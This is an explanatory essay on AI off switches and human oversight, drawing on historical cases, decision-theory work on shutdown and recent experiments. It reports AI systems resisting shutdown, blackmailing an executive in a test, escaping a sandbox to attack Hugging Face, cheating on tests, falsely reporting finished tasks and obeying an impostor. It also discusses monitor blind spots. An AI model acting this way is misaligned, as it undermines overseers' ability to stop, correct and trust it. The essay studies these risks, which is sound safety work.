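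An automatic stop works only if its monitor detects the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show how many ordinary failures the monitor would miss. But they suggest that a company should let staff halt an agent even when no alarm has sounded.

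Frequent false alarms can also make restarting a habit, as it was for the Therac-25 operator in Hamilton. If staff find that 99 out of 100 halted agents were harmless, they may soon approve every restart without checking. A company could prevent some of these careless approvals by having a separate team review restarts and by occasionally planting a dangerous case among the alarms.

Another approach is to check risky actions before they happen. OpenAI's coding tool has a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary tests, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI tried. Checking beforehand leaves less damage to undo, but it slows the agent down, and the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent.

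### When human oversight works

A defender of human oversight can reply that the failures came from giving people an impossible job. People can be a good safeguard if they have enough time, information from outside the system they are checking, the authority to act, and practice in using that authority. The officers at NORAD in 1979 had minutes to decide, direct access to the satellite and radar stations, and regular exercises. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire but lacked most of the other conditions.

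Petrov only partly met the conditions. He had a few minutes, which was enough to think but not to wait for the radar. He had almost no independent information, since the poor visual images came from the same satellite system, and his inference about American strategy could not show whether the satellite was working. He could not order or cancel a launch, but he had the authority to report the alarm as false. He knew the system well and had helped to write its instructions, though he had never faced an alarm like this one. His success therefore owed a lot to his own judgement, and an institution cannot count on every duty officer having the same judgement.

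Institutions can supply more of these conditions than the Soviet Union gave Petrov. Airlines make pilots practise rare emergencies in simulators. Airport scanners sometimes insert a false image of a weapon into a scan of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many weapons they miss. A company can limit its use of a new AI model until staff have had time to watch it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had done this with a model designed to work alone for long periods. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed, paused access, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring.

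People may not use a working off switch even when the danger is clear. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that people passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Anyone there was allowed to press the button, but it was nobody's job, and few people have ever practised doing it.

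Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. This figure probably overstates how often oversight fails, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out many cases in which someone stepped in early enough to prevent harm. In the incidents where an AI agent could have been stopped but was not, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop it, and more vigilance would not have provided those means.

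## Systems that may act against their own off switch

Unlike an escalator, an AI agent with a goal might try to keep people away from its stop button, because being stopped would usually prevent it from reaching that goal. Wiener warned that people may not know in time when to turn a machine off, and such an agent could also make it harder for them to turn it off.

### Why a goal is enough

A program may disable its own off switch even if nobody gave it the goal of staying on because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch first raises its chance of success from 95% to 100%, so a program that picks the plan with the best chance of success will do so.

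This requires neither consciousness nor a fear of death. A chess program guards its queen in much the same way, because it wins more often with one. But unlike the Therac-25, the robot must be able to include the switch in its plans, predict what would happen if someone used it, and interfere.

Researchers call staying switched on instrumentally convergent because it helps with so many goals that systems with very different aims would all have a reason to pursue it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) replies that an agent may have several goals, and that what helps one can hinder another. A robot whose goals include respecting its owner's wishes may leave the switch alone. He adds that a catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent with those goals could have good reason to accept a shutdown that prevents it. Resistance is therefore not inevitable,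 and researchers have looked for goals that would give an agent no reason to interfere.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. When the robot is considering an action, it has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

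Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. A person who never errs would allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting for that person is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the person errs with probability e, they block some good actions and allow some bad ones, and waiting is worth

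0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

The same reasoning works for any action whose value to the person is U. Acting at once is worth the average of U. If the person never errs, waiting is worth U when U is positive and zero when U is negative. On average, waiting is therefore at least as good as acting at once, and it is better whenever the action might be harmful. The robot has a reason to keep the switch working because the person has information that the robot lacks.

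The reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot waits if the person errs less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never |

A robot that is certain of the goal learns nothing from the person's decision, so it can only lose by waiting for someone who might be wrong. This is true even if its certainty is misplaced. For example, say a good action scores 10, a bad one scores −20, and switching off scores 0. If the action is good 90% of the time but the robot is 99% sure of it, the robot will override a person who errs 10% of the time. It then averages 7, whereas waiting would have averaged 7.9.

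A robot should sometimes override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. They also found that designers can't solve the off-switch problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because a robot that has too little information about this is of little use to them.

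The main weakness they identify is that the proof assumes the robot can learn about the goal only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. A robot may also misunderstand people in ways it cannot detect. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about may do better by obeying them, and recommended that designers err on the side of obedience. A more basic difficulty in applying any of this to language models is that the proof assumes the robot's goal is the person's benefit, and developers cannot simply write that goal into a language model. They have to train the model and then infer from its behaviour what it has learned.

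### Interruptions that don't affect learning

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied agents that learn by trial and error, because frequent interruptions can teach these agents unintended behaviour. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for a day's work outdoors and 6 for a day's work indoors. On half of its outdoor days it rains, so staff carry it inside and it receives nothing. Its average reward for outdoor work is then 5, so it learns to stay indoors. If interruptions led to a reward, it could learn to seek them.

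An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. Q-learning, a common learning method, already has this property. It rates an action by the reward it brings plus the value of the best action available next, even if someone then forces the robot to do something else. Carrying the robot inside when it rains therefore doesn't make it rate outdoor work lower. Another method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action actually taken next, even if that action was forced, so it needs a correction. The result also depends on limits on how often people interrupt, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note. The robot must sometimes finish a wet day outdoors to learn how much reward that would bring.

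However, this only stops an agent learning from experience to avoid interruptions. A language model can infer from general knowledge that a shutdown would end its task, even if nobody has ever interrupted it.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks whether an agent can pursue its goals competently and still shut down when someone presses a button, without trying to prevent or cause the press.

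His first theorem concerns an agent that cares only about results, not about whether it interfered with the button to get them. The agent will try to stop anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what would happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what would happen after one. The second theorem shows that an agent able to tell good results from bad ones well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third shows that a patient agent, which gives a lot of weight to later results, may accept worse results now to control the button. Developers want agents that are patient and can tell good results from bad ones.

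Thorstad questions the assumption that the agent cares only about results. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to stay on until someone asks it to shut down. The request is also evidence that carrying on could be harmful. This is a good reply for agents that give weight to people's wishes, but it relies on much the same condition as the off-switch game. The theorems still apply to an agent that gives those wishes no weight.

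One possible solution is to design the agent's goals so that it expects to do exactly as well whether or not someone presses its off switch. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes this balance as nearly impossible to achieve. Any error gives the agent a reason to stop people from pressing the switch or to press it itself.

Thornley instead proposes an agent that has preferences only between futures of the same length. It would try to do well for however long it runs, without trying to run longer. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid-based games where they collected coins and could extend the game by pressing a button. Thorstad objects that such agents choose the short game about as often as the long one, however many coins the long game offers. If the short game offers one coin and the long game offers 100, the agent collects about 50 on average instead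 of 100. This loss arises when the agent could gain by prolonging its own operation, which is the behaviour the design is meant to prevent. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices would rarely need to prolong its operation.

### Ranking obedience above everything else

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) question whether numbers on a single scale can express a duty to obey. If the penalty for evading a shutdown is 1,000 points, an agent still gains by evading it to complete a task worth 1,001. A larger penalty only raises the reward needed to outweigh it. They conclude that obedience must be infinitely more important than any task.

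One design uses lexical priority to put obeying a shutdown order ahead of the agent's task. This works like alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the shutdown order, and considers the task only when choosing among options that are equal in that respect.

If designers can cap the value of every task at 100 points, a penalty of 1,000 is enough to deter deliberate disobedience. An infinite gap between the value of obedience and the value of any task matters more when the agent has to consider small risks. But almost anything an agent does could slightly affect its chance of obeying a future order, so an agent that strictly put obedience first might spend all its effort reducing a one-in-a-billion risk of disobedience and never get to the task. Benavoli and colleagues also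 acknowledge that this ranking would be hard for a model to learn from examples of people's preferences.

Obedience does not ensure a good result either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which also ranks an agent's goals in strict order, includes a proof that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent. An agent that always obeys can still do harm if someone gives it a harmful order or halts it at the wrong moment.

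### An AI whose main goal is its own shutdown

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second. The AI runs inside two sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments, one within the other, with the off switch between them. A weak AI can't get out of the inner sandbox, so it does the useful work. An AI with dangerous abilities gets out, reaches the switch and turns itself off.

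For this to work, any ability that worries the designers must also be enough to get the AI out of the inner sandbox. If they worry about unrestricted internet access, they can create a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. An AI that gained access would go straight to that page. If they worry about manipulation, they can set puzzles about human psychology that are easier than manipulating someone, and let the AI out when it solves them.

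Conitzer lists many ways this could go wrong. The designers might overlook a dangerous ability, so that an AI still confined to the inner sandbox could manipulate people through its text messages. An AI might also use destructive means to shut itself down, or first create other AIs to make sure it stays off. A model trained to complete every task may postpone the shutdown until it has done the useful work.

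His most practical concern is what people would do after the AI shut itself down. People might strengthen the inner sandbox, restart the AI, and repeat this until it was powerful enough to do harm before it reached the switch. Or the AI might work well for years, until people depended on it, and then find out how to turn itself off. The design therefore needs the same fallback as any other off switch, and developers who are willing to leave the AI off.

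### Experiments with current models

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. They gave each model a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, did so in 88–95% of trials in the basic version. The highest rate in any version was 97%.

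Critics replied that the models faced conflicting instructions, because they had been told to solve the problems and nobody had said that shutting down mattered more. Schlatter and colleagues had also tested clearer instructions. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, interference fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message added that this applied even if the task was left unfinished, and to 2% when it said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Moving the instruction to the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions, made most models more likely to interfere.

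Researchers at Google DeepMind then gave three leading models even clearer instructions, explaining that they could allow the shutdown by continuing to request the next task. All interference stopped, even when the researchers added that the shutdown would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. This is hard to explain if the models were trying to preserve themselves. More likely, they were strongly inclined to finish the task and confused about what the instructions required. The behaviour is still a problem for anyone who relies on a model to stop, because people in an emergency may not phrase their orders so carefully.

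In a separate Anthropic experiment, models working for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Several leading models blackmailed him in about 80–96% of runs. The researchers designed the scenario to pressure the models, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models resist shutdown in ordinary use.

To make its tests more realistic, *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write workplace scenarios in which nobody asked for anything harmful and the agent always had a safe option. Perez reports that the 21 AI agents tested misbehaved about 16% of the time when they faced shutdown or new restrictions, compared with 26% when they could save effort by taking a shortcut. The 16% includes acts such as deception and leaking private data, so it does not measure how often agents disabled off switches.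 Another language model judged whether the harmful acts had occurred.

The most recent evidence comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which inserted orders to stop into recordings of agents at work. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6, in 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether an order was genuine. On two sets of programming tasks and a set of recorded sessions with real developers, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three sets, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, failed to comply in 11.7% of trials on one of them.

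In about 61% of the failures in the developer sessions, the model had already confirmed from the signature that the order was genuine. Kimi K3 postponed one shutdown because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". When it received a different message to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it took this as a reason to finish quickly. Some failures were probably mistakes, since in nearly a fifth of those in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

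These rates are much lower than those Schlatter and colleagues found, but the tests were too different to show that models have improved. Biyani and colleagues blocked every command that a model tried to run, so they measured how it responded, not whether it could have kept going. They also did not test whether a model would try to stop people from ordering a shutdown.

### Agents that stop for anyone

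An agent that obeys too readily is also a problem. In a two-week study by Shapira and colleagues (2026), 20 AI researchers interacted with agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own files. One agent, described earlier, gave its administrator rights to a stranger who was using its owner's name. It had judged who its owner was mainly from the display name and the tone of the messages, and did not check further.

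Biyani and colleagues tested this fault by hiding a stop order in files and search results that an agent would read during its task. The models could not check signatures in this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15, whereas Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never did. But without signatures, Fable 5 also ignored 23% of real orders on the same set of tasks and Qwen ignored 47.5%, while Gemini ignored 4%.

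Designers of weapon locks face the same trade-off between a weapon that fails to work when ordered and one that works without an order. Reliable checks on orders make it easier to reduce both errors at once. Fable 5 complied with every real order on those tasks when signatures were available.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks like stronger evidence of resistance, because it involved real systems. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards. It used a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet and other barriers to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion with help from its own AI agents.

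METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. According to Perez, they concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They inferred this from what the agents wrote and did, but a model's written reasoning can be misleading, so the real cause may have been different.

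Perez cites the break-in as a sign that agents can now defeat the mechanisms meant to contain or stop them outside the laboratory too. The case is good evidence about containment but weak evidence about off switches, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face and so could not have ordered them to stop. The agents got past a barrier, apparently to do well on the test. Cheating on tests is common among advanced models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in the same month that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat.

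The break-in still matters for the design of off switches. If agents will get past a barrier to learn more about how a test scores them, they might also interfere with an off switch that would keep them from finishing a task, even if they have no attachment to staying on.

### Putting the switch out of reach

In tests by Biyani and colleagues, the best models nearly always stopped when told. But if a company relied on that alone and ordered 1,000 agents to stop, a 0.3% failure rate would leave three running. A separate control that revokes the agents' passwords would cut off those three. If that control failed 1% of the time, independently of the agents, both safeguards would fail together for about three agents in 100,000.

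The 1% figure holds only if the agents cannot interfere with the control. If an agent that ignores orders can also disable the control, one fault can defeat both safeguards. Perez therefore argues that a stop must depend on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass. The same restriction should cover the administrator accounts that manage those controls and the logs that staff use to decide whether to order a halt. If OpenAI's off switch had depended on the software store where agents gave themselves administrator accounts, the agents could have disabled it.

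It is harder to keep an agent from influencing the people who decide whether to stop it. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could get a perfect score on their test by manipulating its operator into never asking it to stop. An agent can also mislead people without any plan to avoid shutdown. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues several times reported finishing a task when they had not. Staff therefore need evidence that does not come from the agent. For example, a company whose agent pays suppliers should check the bank's record of payments as well as the agent's report.

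Even with an outside switch, it is useful for an agent to accept a halt, because it can then hand over its work first. A sudden loss of access would prevent this. Staff can order the agent to stop, allow ten seconds for the handover, and then cut its access whatever it replies.

Agents able to break out of a sandbox might also break into the system that controls the off switch. No single control is secure against every possible system, which is a reason to have several, run by different organisations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had got past OpenAI's barriers, but Hugging Face controlled its own defences and could shut the agents out without OpenAI's help.

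## Handing over control, and why it is hard to take back

Keeping an off switch out of an agent's reach achieves little if the people who hold it cannot accept the consequences of using it. They may have formal authority, which is the right to overrule a system or turn it off, but lack effective control, which is the ability to do so in practice with consequences they can accept. A hospital's managers may have the right to switch off the software that schedules operations, but if nobody there can still draw up a schedule by hand, they would have to cancel the operations.

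An organisation can lose effective control of a system while keeping formal authority over it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that an organisation may still have legal authority and physical access, yet find it harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They argue this without data, so the evidence has to come from particular cases.

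### How switching off becomes more expensive

Suppose a city automates its ambulance dispatch and keeps its 40 dispatchers to supervise the software. New recruits learn only to use the software. If 15% of the original dispatchers leave each year, about 21 remain after four years and 18 after five. If the city needs 20 to run the service by hand, it loses that ability in the fifth year. Nobody decided to give it up, and the city can still legally turn the software off.

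As the Global Positioning System (GPS) spread, people dropped older methods, and other systems came to rely on it. The US government owns and controls the satellites. In the late 1990s the US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars. In 2010 the government shut down Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio beacons that could have served as a backup. Meanwhile, phone networks, power grids and stock exchanges began to set their clocks by GPS. In January 2016 some satellites broadcast a time that was wrong by 13 millionths of a second, which disrupted telecoms equipment and digital radio.

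A 2019 study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that losing GPS would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day. In the 1980s the same loss would have cost civilians almost nothing. GPS makes no decisions, and the government has as much authority over the satellites as it did then, but turning them off would now be far more expensive.

Managers may not know what depends on a system. Thapa and colleagues warn about "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use at work without approval or any record. A plan for shutting down an AI service would leave out these uses, and managers would discover them only when work stopped.

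### Measured loss of skill

The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres during the three months before the centres introduced such software and the three months after. The centres then used the software on some days but not others, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it.

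| Examinations | Number | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. If using AI had made the doctors worse at working without it, earlier trials would also have exaggerated its benefits, because they compared AI with doctors whose skills it had already weakened.

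However, the study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the software was introduced, and other conditions changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the extra work could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

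The detection rate with AI on is another reason for caution. Such software usually raises detection, but these doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients when using it than they had before it was introduced. That difference could be due to chance. Relying on the software may have reduced the doctors' own detection by more than the software improved it, but a change in patients or workload would produce the same pattern. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

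*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in this study alone. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), then failed to find the effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors did better with AI, but afterwards they were not clearly better or worse than at the start.

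The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to allow for a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the fall seen in Poland. The Polish doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, so they may have relaxed on the days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors knew they no longer had it.

Some skills may fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' aircraft-handling skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. As Bainbridge argued, someone taking over from a machine would need these skills most.

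### Parnas and the missile shield

Military command is a harder test than medicine, because commanders may have only minutes to act and cannot rehearse a real nuclear attack. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a system to shoot down Soviet missiles. Computers would have to track thousands of objects and assign weapons to them faster than people could.

The software engineer David Parnas joined a panel that the SDI office had set up to identify the computing problems, and resigned from it in 1985. According to The New York Times (1985), he had helped develop software for a Navy fighter-bomber and was still a consultant to the Navy. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the essays he sent with his resignation, Parnas (1985) stated that his conclusions did not rest on political judgements.

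Parnas argued that the programmers of Reagan's missile shield could not know in advance how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave, or which of the shield's own computers an attack would destroy. Large programs almost always contain errors when people first use them, and engineers make them reliable by correcting those errors over years of use. The shield's first real use would be in a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could correct the errors. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986), he added that a shield nobody trusted would not let the United States give up the threat of retaliation, so it would not achieve Reagan's purpose.

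His opponents gave several answers. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in a draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. The SDI office expected simulations to provide realistic tests. The Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the office, recommended designing the battle management software and the structure of the whole shield together. It favoured loosely connected groups of weapons that engineers could test separately and that could keep fighting if others failed.

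McCarthy was right about computer science, but a proof can show only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification matches an enemy's plans. Simulations have the same limit, since their builders can include only the attacks they think of. The Eastport proposal was a better answer because it loosened the coupling between groups, though groups running the same software would still share its errors.

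In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of Congress, found a significant probability that software problems would cause the planned missile shield to fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputed this. The United States never built the full shield, so neither view was tested in use.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built Perimeter in case an American strike killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. The system, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on it, and from the journalist David Hoffman's interviews with them and others.

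By these accounts, Soviet leaders would activate Perimeter in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the military leadership failed, a small crew of officers in a deep bunker would have the authority to retaliate by launching rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had considered a version without the crew, but the leadership rejected it, so people kept the decision to retaliate.

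In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said publicly that Perimeter was still in service. Its current design is secret, so outsiders cannot confirm that a crew still decides whether to launch.

Yarynich thought that Perimeter made war less likely, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This would help greatly in a false alarm like the one Petrov faced. But the crew's effective control seems weak, because officers cut off from their superiors and dependent on the system's own sensors would have little basis for refusing to launch. They could still refuse, though, which the fully automatic version would not have allowed.

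### Present commitments on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not legally binding, does not define human control and provides no way to check that either country complies. In December 2024, Congress included a similar statement of policy in the annual defence act. Under that policy, AI should not compromise the principle that people must act deliberately to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision sets no penalty.

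A government can commit to leaving the final decision to a person and still automate the steps before it. Software might assess whether a warning is genuine, estimate how many missiles are coming and rank the possible responses. A president who has ten minutes to decide and sees only the software's assessment has formal authority but little real control. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon addressed part of this problem by promising human involvement in actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision.

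These commitments do not cover missile defence. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a new shield, now called Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in space. These interceptors would have to hit missiles while their engines were still burning, which lasts roughly three to five minutes. Trump's order specifies the kinds of weapon but not which decisions need a person. The Missile Defense Agency began awarding contracts under a related programme in December 2025, and asked companies to use AI where possible. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes a project to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

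With so little time, people may have to authorise the interceptors in advance and let software decide when to fire them. This does not give software the power to launch nuclear weapons. A mistaken interception would be far less dangerous than a mistaken nuclear launch, but it could destroy a rocket carrying a satellite or crew, or alarm another nuclear power. Parnas's objection is somewhat weaker now because Israel and Ukraine have used missile defences against real attacks and could learn from their mistakes, though nobody has that experience with a large nuclear attack.

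### Many automated systems failing together

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how dependence on automated systems could end in a catastrophe that people cannot reverse. He assumed that training would produce some AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would behave well as long as doing so gained it influence, so developers would see good results and give it more to do. Eventually society would depend on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they all failed together, and at that point the influence-seeking systems would have less reason to behave well.

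Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail in unfamiliar conditions. Their failures would make conditions stranger for the rest, causing more to fail, and frightened people would make further mistakes.

The assumption about influence is the most debatable part of the argument, but some of the danger remains without it. Suppose a country has 20 essential services that run on AI, and each has a 1% chance of failing during a crisis. If they fail independently, the chance that at least five fail together is about 1 in 730,000. If half of each service's risk comes from a fault in a model they all share, that fault would bring down all 20 in one of every 200 crises. These figures are invented, but different language models do make many of the same errors.

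Smaller failures may warn people in time, as the Flash Crash led regulators to improve trading halts. Christiano argued that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and would then have little idea how a large one might unfold. His argument seems too pessimistic about ordinary faults, since investigators can learn a lot from small failures. It is more convincing for a system that behaves well until it has a chance to behave badly.

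It is also harder to see why the damage would be permanent if the systems do not seek influence. A failure of 20 services could kill many people, but the survivors could repair the shared model or go back to older methods. Christiano's conclusion holds only if the systems prevent recovery or if people depend on them so deeply that they could not survive long enough to recover.

### Gradual disempowerment

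*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a permanent loss that needs no crisis and no AI system that seeks power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create.
2. AI may come to do most of these things better or more cheaply.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people lose the leverage that came from being needed.
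4. Losses in one area speed up losses in another. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, for example.
5. People could therefore lose their influence for good, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

A government that depends on taxes from wages has a strong reason to keep its people educated, healthy and cooperative. If most of its income came from a few companies running AI, it could neglect them with less harm to itself. Some governments that depend on oil revenue have neglected their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions can keep serving people whose work no longer provides most of the money, at least if those institutions were strong before the change.

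CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, part of a textbook on AI safety, stresses that these changes have no clear line between helpful influence and dangerous dependence. It says that by the time people noticed a problem, reversing course might be like running a modern economy without computers. The comparison supports the claim that reversal would be difficult, but people depend on computers without having lost control over what they are used for. Kulveit and colleagues must also assume that AI would replace people's judgement as well as their labour to argue that people would lose that control.

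### Whether people could take control back

People can regulate a technology after it has spread. Governments required seat belts and cleaner exhausts after cars had become essential. But a law cannot by itself restore a missing alternative. In 2018 Congress called for a land-based backup to GPS timing signals within two years, and the deadline passed without one. Sienicki and Sienicki add that regulators may improve and still fall behind if AI takes on important tasks faster than they learn to supervise it.

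Competition may also help, because a customer who distrusts one AI supplier can switch to another. This protects customers against a single bad supplier, but it doesn't give them a way to manage without automated systems, and rival products may be built on the same model. Competition also puts a company at a disadvantage if it keeps paying for staff and procedures that its rivals have dropped.

The record of past automation is more encouraging, since people have sometimes returned to manual methods. By 2006 most Dutch voters used voting machines, but the Netherlands went back to paper ballots after campaigners showed how easily someone could tamper with the machines. In December 2015 hackers cut off the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews drove to the substations and restored it by hand within about six hours. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars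 in 2015, partly out of concern about attacks on GPS.

In each case, an older method was still available, and enough people knew it or could learn it quickly. Little else depended on the Dutch machines, and an election allows months to prepare. Automation would be much harder to reverse in a service that runs all day and feeds dozens of others. These cases show that people can take back control when they keep a fallback, but are weak evidence about what happens without one.

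Permanence is the hardest part of both arguments to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful human influence over civilisation's long-term direction, together with any realistic way to restore it. Heavy dependence does not meet this definition, and neither does a failure to recover within a few decades. They also separate permanent losses that come with a catastrophe from those that come without one. If c is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, q the chance of avoiding permanent loss after it, and g the chance of permanent loss with no such catastrophe, the total risk is

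c(1 − q) + g

With c at 2% and q at 95%, the first part comes to 0.1%. If g were 1%, even perfect disaster planning would remove only about a tenth of the total. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates, and nobody has a reliable way to measure g. The formula still shows that preparing for Christiano's catastrophe would not be enough to deal with gradual disempowerment.

Keeping the ability to return to manual control can be cheap for a single institution. The city with automated ambulances could have 20 dispatchers each work one shift a month by hand, and train a replacement whenever one left. That comes to 240 shifts a year, or little more than one full-time job. But the city could easily cut that job, because the software works on most days.

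## Why institutions adopt automated systems without adequate safeguards

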